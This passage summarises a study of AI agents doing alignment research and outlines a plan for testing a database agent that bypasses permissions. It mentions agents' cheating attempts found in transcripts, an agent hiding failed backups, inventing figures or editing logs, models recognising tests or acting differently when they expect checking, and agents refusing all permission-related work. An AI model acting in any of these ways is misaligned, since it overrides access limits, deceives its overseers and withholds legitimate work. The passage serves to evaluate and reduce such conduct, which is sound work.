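In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked as alignment researchers, trying to correct ten kinds of misconduct one at a time. They could test their ideas repeatedly on a few public benchmarks, and one run against deception involved more than 150 attempts. According to Anthropic, the best methods against deception closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on those benchmarks. With a gain of that size, a score of 60 out of 100 would rise to 94.

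After so many attempts, that figure is a validation score, so the researchers also tested the best methods on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, in conversations simulated with Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over to all three. The researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. They also had Claude Opus 4.8, which the agents were built on, read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reward training on other tasks.

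For the database team, whose agent bypasses permissions, the plan could look like this:

- **Scenarios for training and tuning.** The team can use the permission scenarios here, including the ones that first revealed the fault. Once it has trained on anything similar, it should stop citing scores on them as evidence that the fault is gone.
- **Locked tests of other misconduct.** These could cover hiding a failed backup, inventing a missing figure or editing a log. The people and models that write the training data shouldn't see the scenarios or even a description of them, since a description can be enough to aim the data.
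- **Real work.** The team should replay sessions from actual customers in a copy of the system and report the misconduct rate separately. If it is much higher than on the artificial scenarios, the model may be recognising the tests.
- **Beliefs about grading.** Some scenarios should come in pairs that differ only in whether the agent has reason to think someone will check its work. A model may distrust what a prompt says about this, so finding no difference is weak evidence, but a large difference is a clear warning.
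- **Refusals and ability.** An agent that refuses every request involving permissions would pass most of these tests and be useless. The team needs ordinary tasks where using a permission is the right thing to do.
- **The final model.** If the team trains for better queries after the alignment training, it has to run the conduct tests again on the model that it will release.

The number of scenarios matters more for conduct than for accuracy, because the team is trying to rule out something rare. If *n* independent scenarios show no misconduct, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. Seeing no misconduct in 300 scenarios therefore leaves room for a rate of up to 1%, at which an agent that met such situations 1,000 times a day could bypass permissions ten times a day.
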